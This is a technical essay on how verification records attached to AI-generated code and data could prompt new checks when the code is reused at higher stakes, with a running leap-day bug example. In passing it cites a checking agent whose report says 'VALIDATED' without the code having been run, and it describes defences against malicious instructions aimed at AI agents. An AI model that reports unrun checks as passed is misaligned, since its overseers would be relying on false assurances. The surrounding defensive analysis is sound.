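# Verification records that travel with AI-generated artifacts, and whether they prompt new checks when the stakes rise

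## What a verification record is and what it would have to do

A verification record is metadata that stays with an artifact and shows who checked it, what they checked, by what method, with what result and for what use. An artifact is any output that people can store, copy and reuse, such as code, a report, a dataset, an image or a mathematical proof. AI systems now produce artifacts cheaply and in large numbers, and people often check one for a modest purpose and later reuse it where a mistake would do far more harm. The next user could see from the record that the old check does not cover the new use. It is harder to establish whether this leads anyone to check again.

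Suppose that in February 2026 an AI agent writes a function that takes a contract's start date as text and returns its end date, one year later. An analyst checks the function's output for 40 sample rows against a ledger and finds no mismatch. The function goes into a weekly internal report on contracts due for renewal, where a wrong date would waste a few minutes of somebody's time. Nine months later, a developer on another team finds the file, sees that it works, and copies it into a service that computes when customers' insurance cover ends. A wrong date there can leave a customer without cover or make the insurer pay a claim it does not owe.

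Suppose the function adds one to the year and leaves the day and month alone. That works for every start date except 29 February, for which it produces a date that does not exist. Microsoft's cloud platform failed because of this mistake. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* describes software that made each new security certificate valid for one year from midnight of the current day. On leap day this gave an end date of 29 February 2013, as Channel Futures reported. The system rejected the date, the certificates failed, monitoring software wrongly treated the failures as broken hardware, and numerous server clusters shut down. Similar but less dramatic bugs are common enough to study in bulk. In *It's About Time*, Tiwari, Chen, Joukov and colleagues (2025) examined 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects. Most were inside a single function,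 a majority involved constructing a date or time value wrongly, and the cause was often a misunderstanding of how a library handles defaults or edge cases.

The analyst compared 40 rows with a ledger, which is a better check than most of those scientists report using on AI-written code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' own accounts of how they check such code and found that 52.8% ran it to see whether it raised errors, 22.5% looked at its output, 7.5% compared the output with an earlier result, and 2.8% used a test suite. But the analyst's 40 contracts all began between March and December 2025, so none began on 29 February. A random sample would probably not have helped, because leap day is one day in 1,461, and 40 start dates drawn at random, evenly across a four-year cycle, would miss it about 97% of the time.

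A check's scope is the properties, inputs and conditions it covered. The stakes of a use are the loss that would follow if an undetected error took effect there. An escalation is reuse at higher stakes than the original check was made for, as when the developer moves the function from the weekly report to the insurance service. A re-verification is a new check suited to the new use. In the example, the function did not change during those nine months, and the original check was adequate for the report.

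### Origin, integrity and verification

Metadata can establish where an artifact came from, whether its bytes have changed, and what somebody checked it for. These are easy to confuse because a single signed file can hold all three.

An origin record states who or what made an artifact and how. To check an artifact's integrity, a program computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes that changes if the file changes. Software engineers tie information to an exact artifact with an attestation, which is a signed, machine-readable statement about it. *Software attestations*, from the industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), divides an attestation into an envelope, which holds the signature, and a statement, which binds the content to particular artifacts. The format doesn't restrict what the content is about, so an attestation can hold an origin record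 or a test result. The signature shows who vouched for the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement is true.

The organizations behind these standards acknowledge their limits. SLSA guards against tampering between source code and finished package, but its documentation lists code quality among the things it does not cover. The JavaScript package registry npm attaches origin records to many packages, and its *Generating provenance statements* warns that such a record does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a signed format for the history of photographs, videos and documents. C2PA explains that this history alone cannot establish whether the content is true or accurate.

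An attack in May 2026 showed that a package can pass checks of origin and integrity and still be malware. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, whose contents ran inside the trusted repository and poisoned a storage cache that the project's release process later loaded. During the release, the planted code took a signing credential from the machine's memory and published the packages directly. Every package had a cryptographically valid attestation that named the correct repository and release process.

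In that attack, the release process included a test step that caught a problem, and both runs that published the packages ended with the status "failure". By then the packages were out, and the standard tools that users run on such attestations do not check whether the run succeeded. The test result was correct, but it stayed on the build server. An attacker who held the signing credential might also have forged a test result, which is a reason not to treat a verification record as a defence against sabotage.

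The insurance developer is in a similar position, though no attacker is involved. The copied file matches its digest, and its origin record correctly gives the agent, the model and the date. The developer can't learn from either that one analyst once tried the file on 40 rows for a weekly report.

Proposals designed for AI output can have the same gap. *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content* (2026) builds its metadata around nine questions about such things as the prompts, the model and its settings, the model's confidence, later modifications and the digital signature. None of them is about what anyone checked. The TODO Group, whose working group on AI agents serves companies' open-source offices, comes closer with a list of what an auditor or customer may ask months after a team has accepted an AI-written change, including what checks took place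 and who approved the result. It also points out that a project's version history shows only who submitted a change, and its automated tests show only whether a defined set of checks passed. But the list has no question about which use the checks were meant to be enough for.

### A minimal record

For the date function, a record that closes the gap could be as short as this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
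| Artifact digest | Fingerprint of the file as it stood at the time of the check |
| Property checked | The computed end date equals the end date in the contract ledger |
| Method | Ran the function on 40 ledger rows with start dates from March to December 2025 and compared every result |
| Checker | A named analyst on the reporting team, not the agent that wrote the code |
| Date | 3 February 2026 |
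| Result | 40 of 40 rows matched |
| Intended use | Weekly internal report on renewals |
| Stakes assumed | A wrong date costs a few minutes, and a person reads each row before acting |
| Known limits | One date format, one-year contracts only, no time zones |

Leap day is missing from the known limits because the analyst never thought of it. But anyone who reads the method field can tell that it was not tested, since the dates used all fall between March and December. The record should therefore include the exact inputs, even when the checker sees nothing remarkable in them, because a list of limits can include only the gaps the checker already had in mind.

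The US Department of Defense already requires most of these fields for its simulation models. Its instruction on the subject (DoD, 2024) sets a minimum that includes the date, the responsible person or organisation, the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the activities, the results, and the model's limitations and risks. The department accredits a model only for a specific purpose, so a model accredited for one study needs new accreditation for the next. No such rule covers the date function, so in practice its acceptance for the weekly report carries over to whoever copies the file.

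The field for stakes has a closer precedent in drug regulation. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft from the US Food and Drug Administration, ties the credibility of an AI model to a "context of use", meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. The risk in that context depends on how much weight the model's output carries relative to other evidence and on how bad a wrong decision would be. Checking should be more stringent when the risk is higher. In one of the agency's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and both factors are high. In another, a model inspects how full drug vials are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong fill level would still be serious, but the model's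 influence is low, so the overall risk is medium.

By this measure, the stakes for the date function are higher in the insurance service, because a wrong date does more damage there and no analyst reads the dates before they take effect. A record labeled only "low stakes" would not show that the analyst's check was missing, so the table entry notes that a person reads each row.

*AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) combines several of these elements in a proposed package for AI-assisted work in education and research. The package contains the finished artifact, an audit record that includes the verification steps, a statement of where the artifact applies and where it does not, a rule for when to stop and call in a human reviewer, and a note on what the artifact needs to run. The declared context must include the intended purpose and the "stakes of error". Shintani scores worked cases to illustrate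 the scheme and describes the scoring thresholds as provisional. The proposal is good evidence that such a record can be specified, but weak evidence about what people do when they receive one.

### Six conditions

For the record to bring about a new check of the date function, six things have to go right in turn.

1. Someone, or some tool, writes the record. Many checks leave nothing behind except a remark that somebody tested the code.

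2. The record is true. The 40 rows really ran and really matched. A summary can also mislead when every line beneath it is accurate. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) gives a sample report from an automatic checking agent with the status "VALIDATED", although the entry for the runtime check is false. The agent tries the code out only when it has sample data, so "validated" can mean that nobody has run the program.

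3. The record survives copying. If the developer copies the file alone, a record stored beside it stays behind. If the developer pastes the function into a larger file, the digest no longer matches. C2PA acknowledges both kinds of trouble for media: people can strip the metadata, and an editing tool that does not support the format can change an image without updating its history. Its remedy is a watermark or a fingerprint lookup, through which software can find a lost record again.

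4. Whoever reuses the artifact notices the record. This may be a person or another AI system. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) ran 2,114 trials with coding assistants. In 16 of them the assistant fetched any of the trust information that the experimenters tracked, and in none did it run a verification command. That information concerned whether to trust a software package rather than the scope of an earlier check, so the result is only a hint of what would happen with a verification record, but it is not an encouraging one.

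5. The reuser compares the record with the new use. The analyst could not have foreseen the insurance service, and the record cannot describe it. Only the developer is in a position to put "weekly internal report" next to "decides when cover ends" and see the difference.

6. The reuser acts on the comparison, by re-verifying the function or by not using it. A new check costs time, and whether it is worth the cost depends on how likely an error is and how much it would cost. The record does not make that decision. SLSA draws the same line for origin records, which supply evidence of what happened and leave it to a separate policy to settle whether that was good enough.

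A gate is an automatic control that blocks a use until the required record is present. It can automate much of the noticing, comparing and acting. But a gate that checks only for a valid verification record would accept the February record and let the faulty function through. To stop the function, the gate would need the intended use from the record, a declaration of the new use from the developer, and a rule for how much the two uses may differ.

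The conditions multiply. Let *p*₁ be the chance that someone writes the record, *p*₂ the chance that it is true given that someone wrote it, and so on, each figure taken given that all the earlier conditions hold. The chance that all six hold is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

If each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, *P* is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how quickly a chain of fairly reliable steps becomes unreliable. To reach 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time. If five steps stay at 90% and one falls to 50%, the total drops to about 30%, and no improvement in the other five can lift it above 50%. A perfect gate that took over the last three steps would raise the original 53% to about 73%. The remaining failures would come from records that are missing, false or separated from their artifacts.

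Trigger reliability, the share of escalations in which re-verification actually happens, matters more than *P*. Some developers would test the function before putting it into an insurance service even if they had never seen a record. If 30% would do so, independently of everything else, trigger reliability with the record is 1 − 0.47 × 0.70, or about 67%, and the record accounts only for the rise from 30%. A record could also prevent checks, because a developer who sees "40 of 40 rows matched" and reads no further may skip a test they would have run on an unlabelled file. In that case, a record that fails at the comparison does more harm than one lost in copying, so an estimate of a record's value has to subtract the checks it prevents from the checks it causes.

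Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the chain. The design of a format determines whether a record has a place for the intended use and the stakes. Audits test whether records are true by comparing them with logs and source material. Field measurements can count how many artifacts have a record, how many records survive copying, and sometimes how many users respond. Experiments with people and with AI systems are the best way to isolate the noticing and comparing steps, because the experimenter can vary the record and keep the artifact fixed, though participants seldom have anything real to lose. Compulsory rules concern the comparison and the action, which they take out of the reuser's discretion. Case reports can follow one artifact through all six conditions, but almost all of them describe failures, because a developer who read the record, tested 29 February and fixed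 the function would leave no incident to write up.

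## Theory: when a changed use calls for a new check

A new check is worth making when it can be expected to prevent a loss larger than its own cost. For the date function, the developer needs four estimates. Let *q* be the chance that an error remains after the analyst's check, *d* the share of such errors that a new check would find, *L* the loss if the error takes effect in the insurance service, and *c* the cost of the new check. Without the check, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. With it, the developer pays *c*, and the expected loss falls to *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, since the check misses some errors. The check therefore pays for itself when

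*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the developer puts *q* at 3%, expects a new check to find 80% of errors, and would spend $300 of working time on it. Then the check is worthwhile once *L* exceeds $300 ÷ (0.03 × 0.80), which is $12,500. If an error costs $50 in the weekly report and $20,000 in a cover date, a new check would save an average of $1.20 for the report and $480 for the cover date, so only the cover date justifies the $300 check.

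The American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, used the same comparison to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The barge broke loose from a New York pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo, 21 hours after its attendant had gone ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident times the injury. Both vary with time and place, so the same barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbor. Hand also held that tying up a barge properly does not always excuse leaving it unattended afterwards. By the same reasoning, the analyst's adequate check in February doesn't settle what the developer ought to do in November.

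The threshold determines whether to check, but not how thoroughly. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical model of AI agents that pass work along a chain, favors the stronger check if its extra cost is no more than the additional loss from inherited errors that it prevents. Suppose a more thorough check of the date function costs $2,000, which is $1,700 more than the ordinary check, and finds 98% of errors instead of 80%. It is worth having once *L* passes about $315,000. The model also separates inherited errors from those a step adds. If the developer's own code swaps the day and the month before calling the function, even a perfect check of the function will not catch that error.

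At very high stakes, the developer should not reuse the function even if it passes the $300 check, which leaves a 0.6% chance of an undetected error. Suppose errors cost almost nothing to fix once found, and the developer could buy a date component that is practically free of errors for $20,000. Then checking is the cheapest option for losses between $12,500 and about $3.3 million, and above that the developer should buy the component. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for AI agents that act on stored information in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. As the possible loss grows, the best decision can change from using the information unchecked, to verifying it, to declining to act. If the verifier is imperfect, the agent should decline without verifying once the possible loss is high enough, because even a favorable result would leave too much risk. A check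 is worth paying for only if its result could change what happens next, so it has no value to a developer who will release the function whatever the test shows.

The analyst's 40-row comparison was a quick check, and its result is evidence the developer can use. For AI reasoning, *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a rule with two thresholds: accept an answer that scores high on a quick check, reject one that scores low, and run a strong check on anything in between. The upper threshold rises if wrongly accepting an answer would do more harm. "40 of 40 rows matched" can therefore be good enough for the report but too weak for the insurance service.

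### Checking early or waiting

The analyst could have paid for a deep check in February, in case somebody later used the function for something more serious. That money would have been wasted if nobody ever did. Waiting avoids the waste, but it relies on somebody doing the check when the more serious use begins.

Let *r* be the chance of an escalation and *t* the trigger reliability. Checking early costs *c* for certain. Waiting costs, on average,

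*r* × [*t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *q* × *d* × *L*].

The first term in the brackets is the cost of the later check if someone does it, and the second is the preventable loss if nobody does. The formula leaves out errors that the check would miss, because they cause the same loss whether or not anyone checks.

Take a 10% chance of escalation and a loss of $2 million, as if one faulty rule affected 100 customers at $20,000 each. A missed check then costs $48,000 on average. If nobody ever re-verifies, waiting costs $4,800, and if everybody does, it costs $30. The early check costs $300. Setting the two options equal and solving for *t* shows that waiting is cheaper only if trigger reliability exceeds

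(*q* × *d* × *L* − *c*/*r*) ÷ (*q* × *d* × *L* − *c*),

which is about 94%. The requirement rises steeply with the stakes:

| Loss if the error takes effect | Average cost of a missed check | Trigger reliability needed for waiting to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $480 | None |
| $250,000 | $6,000 | 53% |
| $500,000 | $12,000 | 77% |
| $2 million | $48,000 | 94% |
| $10 million | $240,000 | 99% |

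If the potential loss is $20,000, the check is worth $480 to a developer who has already decided to use the function in the insurance service. It was worth only $48 to the analyst in February, when there was a 10% chance of such a use. For losses up to $125,000, waiting is cheaper than checking early even if nobody ever re-verifies. If nobody would check without a record, the illustrative chain of six conditions, each met 90% of the time, gives a trigger reliability of about 53%. With that reliability, waiting would be cheaper for losses up to about $250,000. For a $2 million loss, waiting would cost about $2,300, more than seven times as much as checking early.

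The requirement also depends on the chance of escalation. The 94% in the table assumes a 10% chance. It falls to 38% if the chance is 1% and rises above 99% if the chance is 50%. The case for checking a function early is good if it is going into a shared library, but weak if it is for a single report.

The calculation treats early and late checks as equally good, but a later check may find more errors because the checker knows how the function is being used. In February the analyst could not have known that the function would receive start dates from every day of the year, or that nobody would read its results. If an early check would find only half of the errors and a later one 80%, the trigger reliability needed at $2 million drops from 94% to about 57%.

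The developer may also misjudge *q*, for example by reusing an estimate that may have been right for the old use. The threshold for a new check is $37,500 if *q* is 1% and $3,750 if it is 10%. The leap-day error could not take effect in the report as long as every contract in it began between March and December, but it will eventually take effect in the insurance service. The move therefore raises both the chance of a harmful error and the size of the loss.

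Factories also have to decide when to inspect. The manufacturing specialist Papadakis describes the statistician W. E. Deming's criterion that a factory should inspect either every incoming item or none. The criterion assumes that control charts monitor production continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. A team that reuses AI output can seldom assume the same, because a new model or a reworded prompt can change the error rate. In several of the manufacturing cases Papadakis examined, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

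The cost of the check can also change. *The Checking Problem* (2026) considers what follows if this cost holds back AI in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. One implication is that a tool pays off where checking an output costs much less than producing it, but not where checking costs nearly as much as making the decision oneself. A verification record can lower the cost of checking. If the record includes the analyst's comparison script, and the developer can rerun it on new dates for $100, the threshold falls from $12,500 to about $4,200.

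Finally, the formula adds up expected money regardless of who pays or how well they could bear a loss. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that this is the usual way to value information when the decision-maker is risk-neutral. A small firm that could not survive a $2 million loss should check sooner than the formula implies. The developer's team also pays for the check while the insurer or its customers bear the loss, so a team that counts only its own costs will check too rarely, even if its estimates are perfect.

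### Why a digest cannot detect escalation

None of this helps unless somebody notices that the use has changed. A digest can't reveal that change, because it depends only on the file's bytes. The date function had the same bytes in February and November, so its digest stayed the same when the function moved to the insurance service. Correcting a typo in a comment would have changed the digest while the function was still serving the weekly report, even though no new check was needed there.

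The same limit applies to a program that looks only at the file's age, its author, and everything in its verification record. Wang and colleagues describe a delivery address that an AI agent stored 60 days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can use it unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. Any score computed from the stored address is the same in both cases, so no cutoff on that score can be right for both.

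Wang and colleagues propose a gate that intercepts actions with lasting or external effects. It identifies the stored facts an action relies on and weighs the chance that one is wrong against the possible loss. In one test, they kept the action and the evidence fixed and changed only the size of the loss, with 500 cases at each level. The gate verified 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. In the high-loss cases, it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the loss let them through 64.2% of the time. The test shows that a trigger at the place of use can work when a simulator supplies the loss. Outside a simulator, someone may have to enter the loss by hand, and a wrong figure would shift the gate's threshold without warning.

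For the date function, the trigger could be a step in building the insurance service that requires the developer to state what the dates will decide before the file is accepted. But some escalations have no such step. Suppose the reporting team begins to cancel contracts automatically, using the dates in the weekly report. Nobody copies a file or installs a package, yet the person who used to read each row no longer does. To catch that, someone would have to review periodically how people use the report.

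### Integrity labels

An older method in computer security accounts for where data are used by ranking data and the programs that use them on a single scale. The Biba model of 1977 did this for shared military computers. One motivating case was a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs might use it, but emergency logistics would also depend on it, so it needed protection suited to its most critical use. The model therefore gave each piece of data an integrity level based on the damage that tampering could do, and each program a level based on how far its user could be trusted.

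Biba's model has several versions. Under strict integrity, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. Under the low-water-mark rule, a program may read anything, but its level drops to the lowest level it has read, and it may not write to data above that level. In a related version, the data's label drops too, so a derived artifact takes the lowest level among its inputs and the program that wrote it. Biba designed the model to prevent sabotage and expected it to do little about honest mistakes. Applying the model to verification records means using the levels to represent how demanding a check an artifact has passed.

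Researchers now apply the same idea to AI agents, mostly to defend them against malicious instructions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels data as trusted or untrusted. In *SPA* (2026), a summary of a low-integrity email is still low-integrity, because processing can never raise its integrity level. *Kairos* (2026) merges the labels of everything an agent has read and applies them to whatever it writes next, so a doubtful source's label stays attached when the agent's notes carry information from that source into a later session.

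Suppose the company in the running example uses three levels. An artifact is at level 0 if nobody has checked it, level 1 if it has passed a check for uses where a person reads the result before acting, and level 2 if it has passed a check for automatic decisions about customers. The date function is at level 1, and the insurance service needs level 2. Under strict integrity, the service can't load the function. Under the low-water-mark rule, the service can load it, but the dates the service produces are then at level 1, and a claims system that requires level 2 rejects them. Both rules stop the leap-day error, provided the label stays with the function when it is copied and the developer gives the service the correct level.

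But the rule does not detect changes in use that leave the level the same. Once the function has passed a level 2 check for one-year policies, another team can put it into a service for three-month policies without triggering a warning. The lowest level among the inputs can also overstate how reliable their combination is. If ten components each have a 3% chance of containing an error, independently of one another, there is a 26% chance that at least one does, yet the combined product keeps their lowest level. Components that are each correct can also produce errors when combined, for instance if one returns the last day of cover and the other expects the first day without it.

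Biba's low-water-mark labels can only fall, so a scheme for verification records needs a way to raise them. Security researchers call this endorsement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing AI agents, includes an endorsement operation that deliberately weakens the integrity guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement as treating selected untrusted data as trusted "for a defined purpose", much as a verification record with an intended use would. The natural rule is that only a new check may raise a level. When the developer tests 29 February and corrects the function, the corrected file gets a new digest and can receive level 2.

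The main objection is that everything ends up at the lowest level. A program that draws on 200 level 2 components and one unlabelled script is assigned level 0. Biba recognized this problem. Under the low-water-mark rule, a program could lose access to files it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, measured how much this can hinder AI agents in 20 simulated office scenarios. Their labels track trust and who may read the data. They prove that when an action is blocked because the label is too low, reading more data can never unblock it. Their system therefore suggests remedies, such as an approval for one exact action, and lets the agent send a disposable helper to read doubtful material separately. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of tasks, compared with 35% without the suggested remedies and 56.5%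 without the helpers. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so the extra blocking prevented a lot of useful work with no measured gain in safety. A team that has to deliver under such a rule would also have a strong motive to assign high labels freely.

The opposite danger is raising labels too easily. The helpers in APPA can return only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity rating, but Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a value can fit the format and still be false. For example, "2029-02-29" is formatted as a date, but that date doesn't exist, so passing a format test would not justify raising the date function's level.

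Their approvals for a single action offer a possible compromise. Such an approval leaves the label unchanged and does not apply to later actions. The developer could obtain one for the insurance service without vouching for the function in every other automatic decision. The next team would have to ask again, which would take time but also create another opportunity for a check.

### Recording stakes or recording scope

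An integrity level of this kind is a compact record of stakes. A record can also describe the scope of the check. The two fields can disagree about whether a new use needs attention:

| New use of the date function | Compared with the recorded stakes | Compared with the recorded scope |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance service, with start dates all year round | Higher | Outside |
| Another internal report, on contracts that start in February 2028 | Same | Outside |
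| Automatic cancellation of the 40 contracts that the analyst checked | Higher | Inside |

For the insurance service, either field would be enough to prompt a check. For the second report, only the scope field shows that nobody has tried February dates, although an error there would still cost only about $50. In the cancellation case, the stakes field prompts a check that may be unnecessary, because the analyst has already compared those exact results with the ledger. That depends on whether the ledger is accurate enough for cancelling contracts.

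A gate can compare stakes automatically if everyone uses the same scale. Cargo vet, a tool for checking software packages written in the Rust language, has a working one. But a scale that is too coarse hides a rise in stakes. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people deciding whether to accept, verify or discard AI-generated content, uses surveys of trust in AI to set stakes of 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for casual questions. On that scale, the weekly contract report and the insurance service could both count as finance and score 0.85. A scale for verification records has to rate each use by the decision it determines and whether anyone reviews it, and two companies may rate the same use differently.

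The analyst can describe scope accurately in February without a shared scale or guesses about future uses. But somebody has to judge whether that scope fits the new use. A developer who has forgotten about leap years may read "March to December 2025" and see nothing wrong. A program can help by comparing each incoming date with the range in the record. It would flag 29 February, but also every date in January, which the function handles correctly. Almost any new use differs from the old one in some respect, so a gate that stopped for every difference would stop nearly everything. Automatic comparison also fails when the tools share a mistake. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, warns that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will appear to have no problems, and only a person who knows what was meant will notice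 the error.

In the threshold, the stakes field bears on *L*, and the scope field helps the developer estimate *q*, because errors are more likely in cases nobody has checked. If a record has room for only one field, scope is the better choice, because the developer can work out the stakes of the insurance service without the February record but has no other way to learn which dates the analyst tried.

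## Designs: what existing record formats can say about a check

A team can use an existing file format to keep the analyst's result together with the dates behind it. Four families of standards attach metadata to artifacts: software bills of materials, signed attestations, data lineage and content credentials. All of them can identify an artifact, and some can describe a check in detail. They are weaker at recording how an artifact is used and what is at stake, which usually have no dedicated field or depend on optional fields that ordinary software ignores.

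### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, usually with each component's name, version, supplier, license and digest. When researchers announce a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products use that component. The two main formats are System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, which began at the security nonprofit OWASP. Ecma International publishes CycloneDX 1.7 as a standard.

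The insurance service's SBOM could list the date function as a file with its digest. If the developer pasted the function into a larger file, SPDX could describe it as a snippet, a range of lines within that file. But tools that generate SBOMs mostly look for packages that a build installs, so a copied function may be missing unless somebody adds it by hand. Listing the function would show only that the service contains it, not that anybody tested it.

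Further information goes into optional groups of fields, which SPDX calls profiles. SPDX defines nine profiles, and only the Core profile is mandatory, so an SBOM can conform fully without the security or AI profiles. OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0* describes the security profile as covering vulnerabilities, their severity, how they affect a particular piece of software and whether a fix exists.

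An entry on how a vulnerability affects one piece of software is already a verification record with a narrow scope. A guest post on the SLSA website describes such entries in a demonstration project called Fritoto. A scanner found two known vulnerabilities that the project's makers had planted. The release engineers signed statements that Fritoto was not affected, because nobody could exploit the flaws there, and an automatic gate then allowed the release. Another program might contain the same component and use the vulnerable part of it, so its developers would have to make their own assessment.

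SPDX also has three AI fields that resemble the minimal record's entries for stakes, use and limits. The *safetyRiskAssessment* field holds the result of a general safety risk assessment, based on a European Union method for product safety. The *informationAboutApplication* field is free text about how the software uses an AI model, including the decisions the model is meant to make. The *limitation* field is also free text, with a warning that it may not be exhaustive. All three describe an AI system that forms part of a product. The date function is ordinary code written by an AI agent that is not part of the insurance service, so a low risk rating for the agent would not indicate how much harm a wrong cover date could do.

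A newer part of SPDX fits the function better. In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1, which extends the format to safety, hardware and operations. The project warned that features might change before the final release. The *SPDX Safety Profile* (2025) from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, sets out new classes for requirements, verification and evidence, and links between them such as "hasTest" and "hasEvidence". Engineers in regulated industries already collect this material in a safety case, the set of documents that shows a product meets a safety standard. Calendify's talk abstract *SBOMS and supply chains* describes this work as usually manual and scattered across spreadsheets, PDFs and proprietary systems.

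For the report, the requirement would be that the function's end dates match the ledger. The verification would be the analyst's comparison, and the evidence would be the log of 40 matching rows. Suppose the insurance team then adds a requirement that the function return a valid end date for all 1,461 start dates in a four-year cycle. A program that searches for requirements without linked evidence would find this one, even with no information about how a weekly report differs from a cover date. But the insurance team has to write a requirement that specific. If it writes only "returns the correct end date", somebody may link the February log to it, and the program would then not flag the missing check.

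CycloneDX offers a similar structure, called declarations. An organization can define its own standard with requirements and levels, and record how far something conforms to it. According to CycloneDX, a declaration may include claims, evidence, counter-claims, counter-evidence, and ratings for conformance and confidence. In one published example, a third-party assessor verifies a claim about another organization, and signatories take responsibility for the result. CycloneDX also has "attestations", but these are mappings from requirements to claims and need not be signed.

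The insurer could use this structure to write a standard whose requirements increase with the stakes. Level 1 might require a comparison with the ledger. Level 2, for automatic decisions, might also require a test of every start date in a four-year cycle. The analyst's declaration would then support level 1 and contain no claim for the extra requirement at level 2. A colleague who noticed that none of the rows began in January or February could add this as counter-evidence. A reader at another company could look up what "level 1" involved, because the definition of the standard can travel in the same file.

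CycloneDX can also describe the checking process. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* has a section called formulation for recording how someone built, tested, certified or audited an item. It distinguishes declared procedures from observed ones, so a team could record both the test it planned and the steps that actually ran. Together, these parts could hold nearly the whole minimal record, but an SBOM is valid without any of them.

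### The in-toto statement

A signed attestation attaches a claim to one specific artifact. in-toto, an open-source framework hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, provides a common format for claims about any aspect of how people produce software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as having a format version, a list of subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. The subjects are the artifacts, the predicate is the claim, and software uses the predicate type to determine how to read the claim.

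Subjects match only by digest, and the file name is optional. If the statement contains digests from several algorithms, one match is enough. The analyst's statement would therefore still apply if the developer renamed the file or moved it to another team's repository, but not if the developer changed a single character in its contents.

in-toto's maintainers have approved a set of predicates for common purposes, including one for test results. The documentation on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for the Go programming language, lists its contents: an overall result, the configuration, a link, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or produced warnings. The configuration entry could point to the analyst's script and the file of 40 rows by their digests. That would preserve the scope of the check precisely, because anybody with access to the file could look up the dates. There is no field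 for the weekly report or for what a wrong date would cost.

### The SLSA verification summary

SLSA defines a predicate for recording verification, the Verification Summary Attestation. A verifier evaluates an artifact and the attestations about it against a policy, then signs a short verdict. Users who trust the verifier can rely on the verdict without seeing the evidence. SLSA gives confidentiality as another reason for the format, since a producer may want to show that some verification took place without revealing a supplier or an unannounced security fix. The summary therefore leaves out much of the detail the insurance developer would need to judge the scope of the February check.

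The table below shows what the main fields could look like for the date function. It uses plain descriptions for the verifier, the resource and the policy, which are machine-readable identifiers in the real file.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the date function |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The artifact's digest and, optionally, its name | end_date.py, with its digest |
| verifier | Whoever performed the verification | The reporting team's checking service |
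| timeVerified (optional) | When the verification took place | 3 February 2026, 15:20 UTC |
| resourceUri | Normally the place from which users should fetch the artifact | The reporting team's shared code folder |
| policy | The rules that the verifier applied | "Ledger comparison, version 1", with the digest of the policy file |
| inputAttestations (optional) | The evidence that the verifier used | Digest of the signed test result for the 40 rows |
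| verificationResult | PASSED or FAILED | PASSED |
| verifiedLevels | SLSA levels or the organization's own values | INSURER_CHECK_LEVEL_1 |

Other optional fields hold the version of the specification and a count of the artifact's dependencies at each SLSA level, but none records the stakes. SLSA made the date of the check optional in version 1.1, so a valid summary doesn't have to show how old the check is.

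SLSA requires a user's software to complete seven steps before relying on a summary: check the signature, match the artifact's digest, confirm the predicate type, confirm that the verifier fits the signing key, compare resourceUri with the expected value, confirm that the result is PASSED, and look for the expected value in verifiedLevels. Suppose the insurance developer's build tool does all this in November, and the developer took the file from the reporting team's folder, which matches resourceUri. If the insurance service requires INSURER_CHECK_LEVEL_1, or if the developer copies the expected verifiedLevels value from the summary, every step succeeds and the build tool accepts the faulty function.

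SLSA describes comparing resourceUri as a way to make sure the user applies the summary for the producer's intended purpose. In this format, though, the purpose is normally just a location. Checking the location is useful against an attacker who passes off one package as another, but it doesn't help the insurance developer, who already has the right file from the right folder. The policy field would be more informative, since "Ledger comparison" at least gives some indication of what happened in February. Checking that field is not one of the seven steps, however, and SLSA leaves checks of further fields to the user's discretion.

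Real summaries also vary. The October 2025 summary for Fritoto identifies its policy only by digest, so a reader can use it to confirm that a policy file is the right one, but not to find the file. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes records from a tool called Macaron that contain the policy itself but leave verifiedLevels empty. A person can read the policy, but a program that looks for an expected level has nothing to compare it with.

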